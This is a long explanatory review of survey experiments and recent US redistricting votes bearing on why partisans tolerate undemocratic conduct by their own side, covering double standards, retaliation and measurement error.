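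Brailey, Hepplewhite and Moser (2023), in *Direct Replication and Additional Sensitivity and Robustness Analyses for Frederiksen (2022)*, recalculated these figures from the same data and got identical results. They worried that tired or careless respondents might have distorted the ratings, since people spent less time on the later pairs and South Koreans finished the survey unusually fast. Leaving out the fastest, slowest and least attentive people made little difference to the overall findings. The identical results make a calculation error unlikely, although only a new survey could show whether other respondents would answer the same way.

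### A smaller penalty or an outweighed one

Few voters abandon their own party's candidate over undemocratic behaviour. One possible reason is that they judge the behaviour less harshly when their own side is responsible. Another is that they judge it just as harshly but have enough other reasons to vote for the candidate anyway.

Frederiksen's experiment supports the second explanation. Respondents said how much they liked each party before rating the candidates. An undemocratic position lowered a candidate's rating by almost the same amount whether respondents liked or disliked the candidate's party. It lowered the rating slightly more for candidates who shared the respondent's policy views than for those who did not. Belonging to a liked party and sharing the respondent's policy views raised a candidate's rating, undemocratic behaviour lowered it, and these effects were roughly additive.

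Avramovska and colleagues, by contrast, write that most voters "forgive" undemocratic politicians from their preferred party. But their figures don't show whether the penalty is smaller for these politicians than for those from other parties. The last column of the country table only adds the average penalty to the average gain from party loyalty, so it shows that loyalty outweighs the penalty. Frederiksen would not dispute that.

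Votes alone can't show whether people are more lenient towards their own party's candidate. Suppose, as an invented example, that voters rate candidates from 0 to 100 and vote for the one they rate higher. In one country, a party's supporters rate its candidate anywhere from 0 to 100 points above the rival, spread evenly. They take 10 points off any candidate who behaves undemocratically, so if their own candidate does, the 10% who favour that candidate by less than 10 points defect. In a second country, party loyalties are weaker, so the gaps in ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 40 points. Voters there take 10 points off a rival who behaves undemocratically but only 4 off their own candidate, so 10% defect there too.

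| | The penalty is outweighed | The penalty is smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters' lead for their own candidate | 0 to 100 | 0 to 40 |
| Points lost by an undemocratic rival | 10 | 10 |
| Points lost by their own undemocratic candidate | 10 | 4 |
| Share of supporters who defect | 10% | 10% |
| Share if they judged their own candidate like a rival | 10% | 25% |
| Share if every lead were half as large | 20% | 20% |

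The two countries would have the same vote counts but different ratings. This helps reconcile Frederiksen's findings with those of Graham and Svolik, who counted votes. Their formula gives democracy the same weight whichever candidate misbehaves, so it can explain the fall from 11.7 points to 3.5 without assuming that voters judge their own side more gently. Frederiksen suggests that earlier researchers reached pessimistic conclusions mainly because they compared the penalty with the influence of party and policy, rather than checking whether the penalty itself shrank.

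Ratings can also understate the penalty for rivals. A respondent who is already very unlikely to vote for a disliked party's candidate can't give a lower rating when that candidate attacks the courts, so a real double standard could look like equal treatment. This limit might also explain why Frederiksen found slightly larger penalties for candidates with whom respondents agreed, since those candidates' ratings had more room to drop. Brailey and colleagues checked the competence results with a model that treats the five answers as separate categories and found a similar pattern, but they did not run that check on the party loyalty results. Frederiksen's result is therefore stronger evidence against a large partisan discount than against a small one.

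### What might persuade more voters to defect

The two explanations suggest partly different remedies. If voters judge their own side too gently, showing them this could increase defections, from 10% to as much as 25% in the invented example. It would achieve nothing if they already judge both sides by the same standard. Making it easier to switch, for instance by giving voters an acceptable alternative, should help in either case.

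Frederiksen tested this last idea in England in 2022, with 2,100 respondents. Some Labour and Conservative supporters could choose only between candidates of those two parties, while others could also choose a Liberal Democrat, whom most of them presumably disliked less than the main rival. In a second version, all three candidates were on the ballot, and the survey described the Liberal Democrat either as a serious contender in the constituency or as having no chance. The extra option did not increase defection in either version. People who abandoned an undemocratic candidate moved to the Liberal Democrats instead of the main rival.

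This doesn't fit well with the theory that voters stay loyal because of what they would lose by switching, and it could be bad news for democracy under English election rules, where the candidate with the most votes wins the seat. A defector who goes to a third party narrows the undemocratic candidate's lead by one vote, as an abstention would, instead of the two votes from switching to the main rival, so a third party might make that candidate safer. Avramovska and colleagues urge parties to keep undemocratic politicians in check. If most people will vote for whoever their party puts forward, the party's choice of candidate matters more than what voters do afterwards.

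In surveys in ten countries in 2020 and 2021, Frederiksen warned some respondents that democracy was at risk of breaking down. The warning made them see democracy as more fragile, but they punished undemocratic politicians barely more than respondents who had not read it.

A more specific message may work slightly better. In two American studies, *Party over Democracy?* tested the effect of explaining how a politician from the reader's own party had violated a democratic principle, for example by banning opponents' public gatherings. The explanation made no significant difference to a group of students, nearly all of whom already opposed such politicians. It slightly reduced support in a more representative sample of partisans. Some of these partisans may not have recognised the violation until they read the explanation, but others kept supporting the politician even after reading it.

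## Judging the same act differently when one's own side does it

Frederiksen's respondents said how likely they were to vote for each candidate, but not whether they thought the candidate had behaved democratically. Graham and Svolik's respondents did rate undemocratic practices, but they did so a week or more before choosing between candidates, and the practices weren't tied to any candidate or policy. A voter could rate prosecuting journalists as undemocratic, then see it differently when a candidate whose immigration policy they support proposes it. That voter wouldn't knowingly be trading democracy for policy, because the candidate would seem to offer both.

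Krishnarajan (2023) argues in *Rationalizing Democracy* that much of the support for undemocratic politicians arises this way. If so, many voters who appear to be making a trade don't think they are.

### Changing the policy but not the violation

In October and November 2020, about 3,300 Americans read short accounts of an unnamed senator's conduct. Krishnarajan independently varied whether the senator's policy was left-wing or right-wing and whether the senator violated a democratic principle. One set of proposals concerned immigration.

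| | Ordinary proposal | Undemocratic proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | Admit more immigrants | Admit more immigrants and ban outspoken opponents of immigration from protesting in public |
| Right-wing | Admit fewer immigrants | Admit fewer immigrants and ban outspoken supporters of immigration from protesting in public |

In another set, the right-wing senator wanted to lower taxes and unemployment benefits, and proposed to bar trade union leaders from running for Congress for ten years. The left-wing senator wanted to raise both and bar business leaders. Some accounts described smaller offences, such as keeping journalists from conservative or liberal newspapers out of a press conference.

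Each participant read four accounts. After each one, they said whether they approved of the senator's behaviour, which let them express their feelings about it first, and then rated its effect on democracy in the United States from 1 (much less democratic) to 5 (much more democratic). Krishnarajan placed participants on a left-right scale using their views on immigration, taxes and health care.

An ordinary proposal to change immigration policy does not make a country more or less democratic. But the most left-wing and most right-wing tenths of the sample rated ordinary acts they agreed with as about 1 point more democratic than those they disagreed with, a quarter of the largest possible gap. For undemocratic acts, the gap was 0.5 to 0.6 points, or about 15% of the maximum.

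| Share calling the act highly undemocratic | Left-wing respondents | Right-wing respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary act by the other side | 46% | 48% |
| Undemocratic act by the other side | 62% | 51% |
| Undemocratic act by their own side | 36% | 27% |

On average, people rated undemocratic acts lower than ordinary ones. But right-wing respondents condemned left-wing senators almost as often for ordinary acts as for undemocratic ones. Both left-wing and right-wing respondents were more likely to condemn an ordinary act by the other side than an undemocratic act by their own.

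Krishnarajan estimates that 66% of respondents fail to see that an undemocratic act they like is less democratic than an ordinary act they dislike. This figure includes everyone in the parts of the left-right scale where the average ratings show that pattern (36% of the sample on the left and 30% on the right), regardless of their own answers, so some of them may have judged the acts fairly.

Respondents also explained their ratings in their own words. Krishnarajan expected that a right-wing respondent, for example, might ignore the protest ban and answer as if the question were about immigration, or might reason that less immigration is good for the country and therefore good for democracy. People whose ratings showed the bias wrote more about immigration, taxes, "country" and "people", while the others wrote more about speech, protest and voting. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show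 whether the first group had overlooked the ban or had noticed it and preferred to write about something else. Krishnarajan leaves open whether the process is conscious.

Different definitions of democracy can't explain much of this bias. Before respondents read anything, Krishnarajan had them choose the most important feature of democracy from a list of eight. They later had to say how the senator's behaviour affected that feature, such as free and fair elections. The bias remained even when the senator had violated the feature they had chosen. Some respondents may still have used the question to show support for their side.

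In February 2021, Krishnarajan repeated the main parts of the experiment with more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies, including a new American sample. The gaps were almost twice as large as in the first American survey. In most countries, over half of those who saw an undemocratic act they agreed with did not recognise it as undemocratic. The share was lowest in Denmark and Norway and highest in India, the Czech Republic, Argentina and Mexico, although Krishnarajan suspects that the quality of the Indian survey may have been poor. There was no consistent pattern in Israel, and the results for right-wing respondents in Taiwan and Tunisia were not statistically significant.

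People in less democratic countries were more likely to overlook violations. This tendency might help explain why those countries are less democratic, or it may have developed because people there grew used to hearing their governments describe such acts as democratic. A survey taken at a single time can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The same powers under different presidents

The senators in Krishnarajan's study had no party, but Simonovits, McCoy and Littvay (2022) studied party directly in *Democratic Hypocrisy and Out-Group Threat*. They asked Americans to imagine their own party in or out of power and say whether they would support measures that erode democratic norms. Support was higher when their own party governed, especially among strong partisans and people who felt threatened by the other party. The researchers call this democratic hypocrisy.

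The same team then studied real changes of president in *It's Not Just Trump* (Littvay, McCoy and Simonovits, 2024). They used American surveys from seven years between 2006 and 2021 that included a question on whether a president could ever be justified in shutting down Congress. About 27% of those who supported the president's party said yes, compared with about 11% of those who supported the other party. The gap was 10 points when the president's party controlled Congress and more than 26 points when it did not.

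The president's supporters were most willing to close Congress when it could obstruct the president. This suggests that many of them understood what closing it would achieve. That fits the view that they knowingly gave up a democratic principle better than the view that they didn't notice they were doing so. But supporters can also persuade themselves that an obstructive Congress is defying the people, so the result doesn't rule out Krishnarajan's explanation.

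Littvay and colleagues also ran their own surveys in August 2020, under Donald Trump, and in December 2021, under Joe Biden. They asked about 16 measures, ranging from changing the size of the Supreme Court, which is legal, to ignoring court rulings. Average support fell by 13.6 points among Republicans and rose by 10.6 points among Democrats. Even so, in both surveys a majority of respondents rejected every measure except governing by executive order.

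Surveys taken only during Trump's presidency had made Republicans look much more tolerant of such measures than Democrats. Averaged over the two presidents, the difference was small, at 34.1% support among Republicans and 31.1% among Democrats. New America's *Democracy Hypocrisy* reports a larger difference, with 45% of Democrats but only 13% of Republicans consistently supporting democratic norms over several rounds of questions. Both results could be right, because a person who accepts just one of many violations fails a test of consistency but hardly affects an average.

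The parties also differ on particular norms. Republicans were more willing than Democrats to accept candidates who reject election results, whoever was president, and Democrats were more willing to change the size of the Supreme Court. In two experiments with 2,352 people, *Partisan or Principled?* (2025) also found that supporters of both parties are more tolerant of violations that help their own side, though not always equally. Petrova (2026) writes in *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party* that such differences may depend more on the issue than on how much each party's supporters value democracy.

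### Partisans who admit that their party cheated

Aarslew (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Krishnarajan's in *Why Don't Partisans Sanction Electoral Malpractice?*, a study of electoral fraud. Aarslew surveyed about 2,500 people in each of Denmark and Mexico and asked them to imagine that a real party, such as the Danish Social Democrats or Mexico's Morena, had just won a national election. Some then read that many voters had received money to vote for the party, that many had faced threats of losing welfare benefits, or that someone had added fake ballots. A comparison group read only that there had been more television debates than usual.

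Respondents rated how fair the election was, how much they liked the new government and how far it had a right to make binding decisions. Aarslew found no evidence that partisans excused their own side. On average, news of cheating reduced support for the government by 37 percentage points in Denmark and 20 in Mexico. Support fell at least as much among supporters of the party that cheated as among its opponents.

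Opponents liked the government less to begin with, so their ratings had less room to fall. As a proportion of its starting level, support in Denmark fell by 48% among the party's strong supporters and by 60% among its strong opponents. In Mexico, it fell by 31% and 40%. Aarslew reads the results as evidence against a double standard, but the proportional drops are consistent with a modest one.

Danes who strongly supported the cheating party rated its government's legitimacy at 2.64 out of 5 on average. Even people who strongly disliked a government that had won cleanly gave it 3.17. So strong partisans seemed to see a clean government of the other side as more legitimate than a cheating government of their own.

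Strong supporters of a party liked its government more when it had cheated than strong opponents liked it when it had not, by about 30 percentage points in Denmark and 38 in Mexico. No respondent chose between two governments, but these figures suggest that a strong partisan who detests the other side would keep their own party in office even knowing that it had cheated.

Strong supporters' choices depended heavily on how much they disliked the alternative. When the clean government belonged to a party they disliked only moderately, the cheating party's advantage among them fell to 17 points in Mexico and 6 in Denmark, where it was barely distinguishable from zero. Aarslew infers that many partisans would punish cheating if they had a tolerable alternative. Frederiksen's English experiment gives some reason for caution, since adding the Liberal Democrats as an option did not increase defection.

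### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Krishnarajan compared people's final judgements of the same act, while Aarslew measured how much cheating changed those judgements. Applying Aarslew's method to Krishnarajan's figures removes much of the conflict between their results.

Krishnarajan's most left-wing and right-wing respondents rated acts they liked about 1 point higher than acts they disliked when the behaviour was ordinary, but only 0.5 to 0.6 points higher when it was undemocratic. The violation therefore lowered the rating of a liked act by 0.4 to 0.5 points more than that of a disliked one. By this measure, people reacted more strongly to violations by their own side, probably because they already rated the other side's ordinary acts so low that those ratings couldn't fall much further.

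Both sets of results fit the additive pattern in Frederiksen's experiment, since people can lower their rating of their own side when it breaks a rule and still rate it above the other side. A biased final rating therefore doesn't prove that the voter missed the violation.

The studies also asked different questions. Krishnarajan asked about the senator's behaviour as a whole, including policy, so a respondent could reasonably have been thinking mostly about immigration. Aarslew's stories contained no policy, and the fairness question was only about the election. Aarslew also presented the cheating as established fact, and suggests that partisans might find more excuses if the evidence were disputed.

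That might explain the lack of bias in Denmark and Mexico, but clear violations don't always reduce bias. Krishnarajan's respondents disagreed more about flagrant proposals, such as barring union leaders from Congress, than about small offences. Partisans may find it harder to deny that an event took place than to deny that a proposal is undemocratic.

### Majority rule and other sincere reasons

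A voter who approves of a power grab may sincerely believe it is democratic. *The Majoritarian Threat to Liberal Democracy* (Grossman, Kronick and colleagues, 2021) uses two survey experiments to argue that many Americans are majoritarians, who regard whatever a popularly elected leader does as democratic. Such voters see nothing wrong when a governor with a clear mandate overrides the courts. They have not misread the act to protect their party, and they do not think they have traded democracy away.

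A consistent majoritarian would allow the other party's leaders the same freedom. Majoritarianism alone therefore can't easily explain the reversal between 2020 and 2021 in the surveys by Littvay and colleagues. Democrats could have believed that Trump lacked a mandate because he lost the popular vote in 2016, but Republicans had no such reason to become less permissive under Biden, unless they believed his victory was fraudulent. Some voters may well be consistent majoritarians, but the average shift from one president to the next must come from people who are not.

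*Subverting democracy in the name of democracy* (Bor and Mazepus, 2026) tested whether people are more willing to accept a law when the governing party appeals to its majority. Just before the 2024 election, 3,008 Americans read a realistic news story about a law that let a state's secretary of state appoint election commissioners and order new elections. The governing party defended the law by citing its firm majority in one version, said it would stop the other party's fraud in another, and declined to comment in a third. Respondents were more tolerant of the law when their own party had passed it. The justifications made little difference, and many people couldn't remember them afterwards.

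In Poland, 2,000 people read about a government taking control of the media, in a version that pushed them to notice the justification for it. This time the justification raised support slightly, but only among the governing party's supporters. If people had accepted it out of a sincere belief in majority rule, it should have persuaded opponents as well.

These results don't refute Grossman and colleagues, because readers of the American story learned at the start that the legislature's majority had passed the law. A majoritarian would not have needed a spokesperson to repeat it. Bor and Mazepus also cite experiments in Britain and Spain in which majoritarian arguments did increase support for weakening the courts or expanding executive power.

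People may also hold different beliefs about what each party would do with a new power. A Democrat might expect a Democratic governor to give up emergency powers after a month and a Republican governor to keep them. Approving of the powers only for the Democratic governor would then rest on a prediction, which could be wrong without being a double standard. The greater hypocrisy among people who felt threatened by the other party fits this explanation and ordinary partisan bias equally well. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to change what people expect of the other party and see whether their judgements change.

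Different predictions can't easily explain Krishnarajan's results, since the accounts spelled out what the senator wanted to ban. There was also little to predict in Aarslew's experiments, where the cheating had already happened.

### What information about the rules could change

Why people vote as they do affects whether telling them about a violation can change their minds. In Graham and Svolik's formula, an undemocratic candidate's value to the voter falls by δM, where δ is the weight the voter puts on democracy and M is 1 for any candidate who breaks the rules. Suppose instead that M is how undemocratic the act seems to the voter, from 0 to 1.

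In the earlier invented example, a candidate shares the voter's tax policy but would close newspapers, and a voter who chose the democratic rival would lose 16 points on tax policy. One voter has a δ of 10 and recognizes that the closures are undemocratic, so M is 1 and the loss is 10. Another cares much more about democracy, with a δ of 40, but half-believes that the newspapers deserve it, so M is 0.25 and the loss is again 10. Both losses are below 16, so both voters choose the candidate who would close newspapers. If someone convinces the second voter that the closures are plainly undemocratic, the loss rises to 40 and that voter switches to the rival. The first voter already knew this, and would switch only for a rival with a more acceptable tax policy.

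Even the second voter may be hard to convince. Naming the democratic principle at stake did not remove the bias in Krishnarajan's survey. Every American in Bor and Mazepus's experiment read a warning from a non-partisan organisation that the law let the governor usurp control of election results, yet supporters of the governing party were more lenient than other respondents. The experiment had no version without the warning, so it can't show how much the warning helped. The explanations tested in *Party over Democracy?* helped only slightly.

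Information is most likely to help people who didn't know the rule or its purpose, for example why an independent commission counts the votes. It probably helps people less if they want to believe that their party is in the right. Few of Krishnarajan's respondents probably needed an explanation of how banning union leaders from running for Congress for ten years restricts the right to run.

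## Breaking rules because the other side might do it first

A voter can know what a democratic rule is for and still support breaking it because they expect the other party to break it first. They think the rule will fail anyway and don't want their side to be the only one following it. This is different from misjudging the act or simply giving up democracy for lower taxes.

Breaking rules because the other side might do it first looks like an ordinary double standard unless researchers change what people expect of the other party. Braley, Lenz and colleagues (2023) did this in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*.

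### What partisans expect of each other

Americans badly underestimate how much supporters of the other party value democracy. Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy*, asked 2,200 people in two studies how much they valued features of democracy such as free and fair elections, and how much they thought other people did. Supporters of both parties valued these features, but Democrats estimated that the average Democrat valued them 56% more than the average Republican did in the first study, and 77% more in the second. Republicans' estimates favored their own party by 82% and 88%.

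Braley and colleagues first surveyed 1,973 American partisans. The more willing people thought their opponents were to subvert democratic norms, the more willing they were to do it themselves. This could be because fear of the other side makes people readier to break rules, or because people who would readily break rules assume that everyone else would too.

In two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, Braley and colleagues showed partisans that their opponents were more committed to democratic norms than they had thought. The participants then became more committed to those norms themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who break them. This suggests that partisans support breaking democratic norms partly because they expect the other side to break them.

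Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke (2025), in *Replication of "Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding"*, repeated the test in Germany, where voters face several rival parties instead of one. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to subvert democratic norms averaged 0.25 among people who did not get the correction and 0.19 among those who did. The difference is 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), 8% larger than in the original study. The effect is respectable for a few minutes of reading, but people who got the correction were still about three quarters as willing to subvert democratic norms as those who did not.

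### A game in which both sides prefer restraint

The table shows how two parties that both prefer democracy could still damage it. Each party either keeps or breaks the rules, and each cell gives the value of the result to Party A, then to Party B. The numbers are invented.

| | Party B keeps the rules | Party B breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Party A keeps the rules** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Party A breaks the rules** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

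Each party's best outcome is for both to keep the rules. If Party B keeps them, Party A gets 4 by keeping them too and 3 by breaking them. But if Party B breaks them, Party A gets 0 by keeping them and 2 by breaking them too.

Party A has to choose without knowing what Party B will do. Let p be the probability, in Party A's view, that Party B will break the rules. Keeping them is then worth 4(1 − p) to Party A on average, and breaking them is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, which simplifies to 3 − p. Keeping the rules is the better choice only if

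4 − 4p > 3 − p

which means that p must be below 1/3.

Suppose Party A thinks there is an even chance that Party B will cheat. Breaking the rules is then worth 2.5 to Party A and keeping them is worth 2, so it breaks them. If it learns that the chance is only one in five, keeping the rules is worth 3.2 and breaking them 2.8, so it keeps them. Party A values democracy equally in both cases. Accusing the other party of planning to break a rule is therefore an easy way for politicians to win their supporters' consent to break it themselves.

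This result depends on breaking the rules alone being worth only 3. If it were worth 5, breaking them would be worth 5 − 3p, which is more than 4 − 4p whatever p is. Both parties would then break the rules even if each trusted the other completely, and a party reassured that its opponent would follow the rules would only learn that it could take advantage of that opponent. A voter who mostly wants fair elections may be in the first situation, while a politician who stands to gain five seats is in the second. Governments considering looser AI rules because China might loosen its own face a similar question.

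### A larger test of 25 treatments

Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues compared this kind of correction with many alternatives in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024). They invited ideas from anyone, received 252 from 419 people in 17 countries, and tested 25 of them at the same time on 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they supported undemocratic practices by their own party, such as refusing to accept an election defeat. People who received no treatment averaged 26.5.

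Six treatments lowered that figure. The four strongest were these:

| What participants saw | Change in support for undemocratic practices (points) |
|---|---|
| Survey results showing that few supporters of the other party back undemocratic actions | −5.8 |
| A video of unrest and repression in countries where democracy had collapsed, ending with the 2021 attack on the US Capitol | −4.7 |
| A video of Democrats and Republicans discovering that the other side is less extreme than they expected | −2.2 |
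| A campaign advert in which both candidates for governor of Utah promise to accept the result | −2.2 |

The winning intervention is essentially the correction that Braley and colleagues used. Several of them also co-authored the megastudy, so the German replication is the more independent check.

Other reassuring messages did much worse. Telling people how the other party's supporters felt about state laws that would unfairly help their own side had no clear effect on support for undemocratic practices. Another message, that their opponents would not accept disasters such as large numbers of COVID-19 deaths in return for better odds at the next election, increased that support. So did an article saying that the readers' own party dominated politics and would go on doing so, which addressed the fear of losing rather than the fear that the other party would cheat. Perhaps people who feel sure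 of winning worry less about what the other side could do to them later.

The video about collapsing democracies also raised support for political violence by 2.3 points, mainly among the most conservative Republicans, many of whom may have seen the Capitol rioters as legitimate protesters.

The effects also faded quickly. When Voelkel and colleagues questioned 8,644 people again about two weeks later, only one of the ten effects they retested on support for undemocratic practices or violence had lasted. On average, the effects on support for undemocratic practices had shrunk to 7% of their original size. At that rate, the largest reduction would fall from 5.8 points to 0.4. The researchers wanted to compare strategies and did not expect one short online session to change people permanently. They suggest repeating the successful messages through schools, journalism and politicians' speeches.

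The winning correction also leaves out whether people would still vote for rule-breakers in their own party. Untreated participants scored only 26.5 for supporting undemocratic practices, but 52.5 for willingness to vote for candidates of their own party who had engaged in them. A worried Democrat who reads the correction learns, accurately, that few Republicans approve of rule-breaking. But the Democrat is worried about Republican politicians and has more reason to care whether Republican voters would stop them, and the evidence on that is less reassuring.

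### Whether dislike of the other side is to blame

In *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) found no change in support for democratic norms when they reduced affective polarization, the dislike and distrust of people who support the other party. In five experiments with 12,341 people, they lowered participants' dislike of the other party by as much as it had grown over about three decades. Affective polarization seems an obvious reason to fear the other party's supporters, and many researchers had expected that reducing it would also make people more democratic.

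The megastudy's results are mostly consistent with this. Of the 25 treatments, 23 reduced dislike of the other party, but the ones that reduced it most were only slightly more likely to reduce support for undemocratic practices (a correlation of 0.25). Academics who predicted the results expected a correlation of 0.46. Three treatments reduced dislike of the other party but increased support for undemocratic practices.

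Willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates was more closely correlated with dislike, at 0.56. Six treatments clearly reduced it, including the four that reduced dislike most. Voelkel and colleagues think earlier experiments could have missed the link because their treatments had weaker effects on dislike. They suggest that dislike has little to do with whether people find an act acceptable, but matters when they vote, because rejecting their own candidate helps the party they dislike. Graham and Svolik's model would also predict this, since voters who dislike the other party more lose more by defecting to it. Correcting exaggerated beliefs about the other party and warning of democratic collapse reduced willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates more than reducing dislike did.

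The United States may be unusual here. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes a multi-country experiment. Reducing polarization increased support for democratic principles in every country except the United States, where it had no effect.

### Texas, California and the maps that followed

In the experiments, people misjudged their opponents, and researchers could correct those misjudgments. The contest over electoral maps that began in Texas in 2025 is a harder case because one side really had moved first.

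American states normally redraw their districts for the House of Representatives once a decade, after the census. In the summer of 2025, Trump urged Republicans to redraw theirs early to avoid losing the House in 2026. Texas adopted a map in August that could add five Republican seats to the 25 of 38 the party held. California's Democratic legislature responded with a map that could add five Democratic seats to the 43 of 52 the party held there. California voters approved it that November as Proposition 50, which set aside the independent commission's map until after the 2030 census.

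Other states followed. By June 2026, according to ABC News' *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026), Republicans hoped to gain as many as 16 seats from new maps in eight states, and Democrats hoped to gain six from California and Utah. But Republicans in Kansas and Democrats in Illinois refused to take part, and new maps passed the lower chambers in Indiana, South Carolina and Maryland but failed in the state senates.

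Voters had a direct say in five states:

| Vote | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California, November 2025 | A Democratic map in response to Texas | Approved |
| Virginia, April 2026 | A Democratic map worth up to four seats | Approved, but the state's Supreme Court struck it down |
| Missouri, November 2026 | A Republican map worth one seat | Rejected by 62% |
| Maryland, November 2026 | A constitutional amendment that lets Democrats redraw the map | Approved by about 60% |
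| Colorado, November 2026 | Limits on redrawing maps between censuses | Rejected |

Missouri offers the most encouraging evidence that voters will restrain their own party. Republicans held six of the state's eight House seats, and their new map split up Kansas City to take a seventh. Opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and in September 2026 the state's Supreme Court stopped officials from using the map before the vote. Nichanian (2026) reports in *Missourians Veto New Gerrymander* that the map's opponents won 71% in Jackson County, which includes Kansas City, but also won comfortably statewide.

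Democrats had a very good year, but such a large margin in a Republican state suggests that a fair number of Republicans voted against their own party's map. The referendum made this easier because Missouri Republicans could reject the map and still vote for every Republican on the ballot. In an ordinary election, a Republican who objects to gerrymandering has to help elect a Democrat to do anything about it.

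In California, Virginia and Maryland, mostly Democratic electorates approved maps or rules that favoured Democrats. They may have been retaliating, as Braley's research would suggest, or they may simply have wanted more seats and used retaliation as an excuse. The results alone can't show which. Maryland's campaigners presented the measure as self-defence, with signs that linked a yes vote to stopping Trump. Baltimore also backed it, although a new map could split the city among several districts and weaken its political influence (Jayaraman, 2026, *Baltimore voters embrace redistricting despite risk to city's political influence*). Voters there were willing to take that risk, but either fear or party loyalty could explain why.

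Comparing Missouri and California doesn't settle the matter either. Missouri's Republicans were joining a redistricting push that their party had started, while California's Democrats were responding to one, so voters may have been judging who moved first. But the two electorates also support different parties. A fairer test would need a state where Republicans retaliated against a Democratic map, and this round of redistricting had no clear example.

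### Does retaliation defend democracy or erode it?

The case for retaliation rests on the partisan balance of the whole House, which stays about the same if Texas moves five seats towards Republicans and California moves five towards Democrats. Had California done nothing, the party that broke the custom would have gained seats, and possibly the majority it needed to go further. On this view, a party that keeps the rules whatever its opponent does gives that opponent an incentive to break them.

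Retaliation might also deter the next attempt. In the harsher version of the game, a party gets 5 if it breaks the rules while the other side follows them. If both sides follow the rules for three elections, a party gets 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. If it breaks the rules in the first election and faces retaliation in the next two, it gets 5 + 2 + 2 = 9. The threat of retaliation makes restraint the better choice even for a party that doesn't care about fairness, as long as it believes the threat and plans beyond the next election.

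Some Democrats go further and see retaliation as a way to reach a truce. In *How every state could draw a new House map for 2028*, Wolf (2026) argues that Democrats can now rebalance the national map and eventually end gerrymandering. Republicans still have the advantage overall. In *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, Rakich (2026) calculates that Republicans won several more seats in 2026 than they would have under the old maps, even though Democrats won at least 257 seats.

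Critics of retaliation can point out that it harms voters who did nothing to provoke it. Republicans in California did not draw the Texas map, but they lose representation when California retaliates, and Democrats in Texas regain none. In Virginia, the map that voters approved could have widened the Democrats' lead in House seats from 6–5 to 10–1, according to WMEQ's *Virginia Supreme Court Issues Ruling On New Congressional Map* (2026). Two unfair maps may offset each other in Congress and still be unfair to the voters in both states. Kosuke Imai, a Harvard political scientist, told Cameron (2026), in *Why Republican redistricting flopped*, that gerrymandering reduces competition even when the party behind it loses seats.

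Deterrence doesn't have a good record here either. California's vote did not end the contest, and several Southern states drew new maps after a US Supreme Court ruling in April 2026 weakened the Voting Rights Act's protection of majority-Black districts. More states might have joined in without California's example. But the election itself may prove a better deterrent. Political Wire's *Where the Redistricting Battle Could Go* (2026) quotes an NBC News report that Republicans had become more cautious after their heavy losses, while Democrats in at least four states were keeping open the option of new maps.

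The two sides also disagree about who started it. Democrats say it began in Texas in 2025. Republicans can point to the Democrats' 2011 redistricting in Maryland, and to another Democratic plan there that a court struck down in 2022. If each party can always find an earlier offence, it can treat every new map as a response and never has to stop redrawing them.

Maryland's 2026 amendment shows how retaliation can go beyond its purpose. Democrats already held seven of the state's eight congressional seats. The amendment would exempt congressional districts from the rule that they be compact and respect natural boundaries, so Democrats could stretch a district across the Chesapeake Bay to win the eighth seat (Lieb 2026, *Maryland court rules Democratic-backed redistricting amendment cannot go on November ballot*). A judge ordered the question off the ballot, partly because lawmakers had missed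 their own deadline and partly because the wording, which said that the amendment merely "clarifies" the rules, was "intentionally misleading". The state's Supreme Court restored it a week later.

California's measure is easier to defend than Maryland's. It roughly matched what Texas had done, it had an end date, and voters knew what map they were approving. Maryland's indefinitely removes a constitutional protection to gain a seat that Democrats would want whatever Texas did. Its supporters can correctly reply that the Republican maps are still in force, but that argument would justify almost any map in any Democratic state.

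A correction like the one Braley and colleagues tested would have little effect on these voters, because their belief about the other side is accurate. They would need a rule that binds both parties at once, and Congress has the power to set one for House districts in every state. Colorado's vote may reflect this. *Colorado voters reject mid-decade redistricting restrictions* (Stella, 2026) describes the failed measure as an attempt to keep the state out of the contest. A voter could sensibly reject it and still support a national ban, because the measure would have bound Colorado but not Texas.

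## Whether surveys measure commitment to democracy

Most of the evidence that people put party before democracy comes from online surveys, though some comes from real ballots in Missouri and Colorado. Some survey respondents barely read the questions, and none has to live under the politicians they choose. Careless answers tend to make the public look less committed to democracy than it is, while the wish to give a respectable answer does the opposite, so it isn't obvious which way the evidence as a whole is biased.

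### Careless answers

Suppose that 3% of people hold a view and that 10% of respondents answer a yes-or-no question about it at random. Half of the random answers are yes, which adds 5 percentage points to the result. The other 90% of respondents answer truthfully and add 2.7 points, so the survey reports 7.7%, more than two and a half times the true figure. If half the public held the view, the same random answering would leave the result at 50%. The distortion is worst for rare attitudes, which would include support for killing political opponents if few people hold that view.

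In *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022), Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues examined whether random answers had inflated survey estimates of Americans' support for political violence, which ranged from 8% to 40%. A common question asked how far violence was justified and offered five answers, from "not at all" to "a great deal". Researchers counted every answer except "not at all" as support, so a person who chose at random had an 80% chance of being counted as a supporter. If nobody supported violence and 31% of respondents answered at random, the survey would show 24.8% support.

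In four experiments with about 4,900 Democrats and Republicans, Westwood's team described particular crimes instead. One invented news story was about a politically motivated murder in Iowa. Respondents were then asked to name the state, which the story had mentioned more than once. Among those who named it correctly, 4.4% said the killing was justified, compared with 33.8% of those who did not. When the team repeated the experiment with a different survey company, the figures were 5.9% and 28.3%. The median of the earlier estimates was 18.5%, compared with 2.9% for the new ones.

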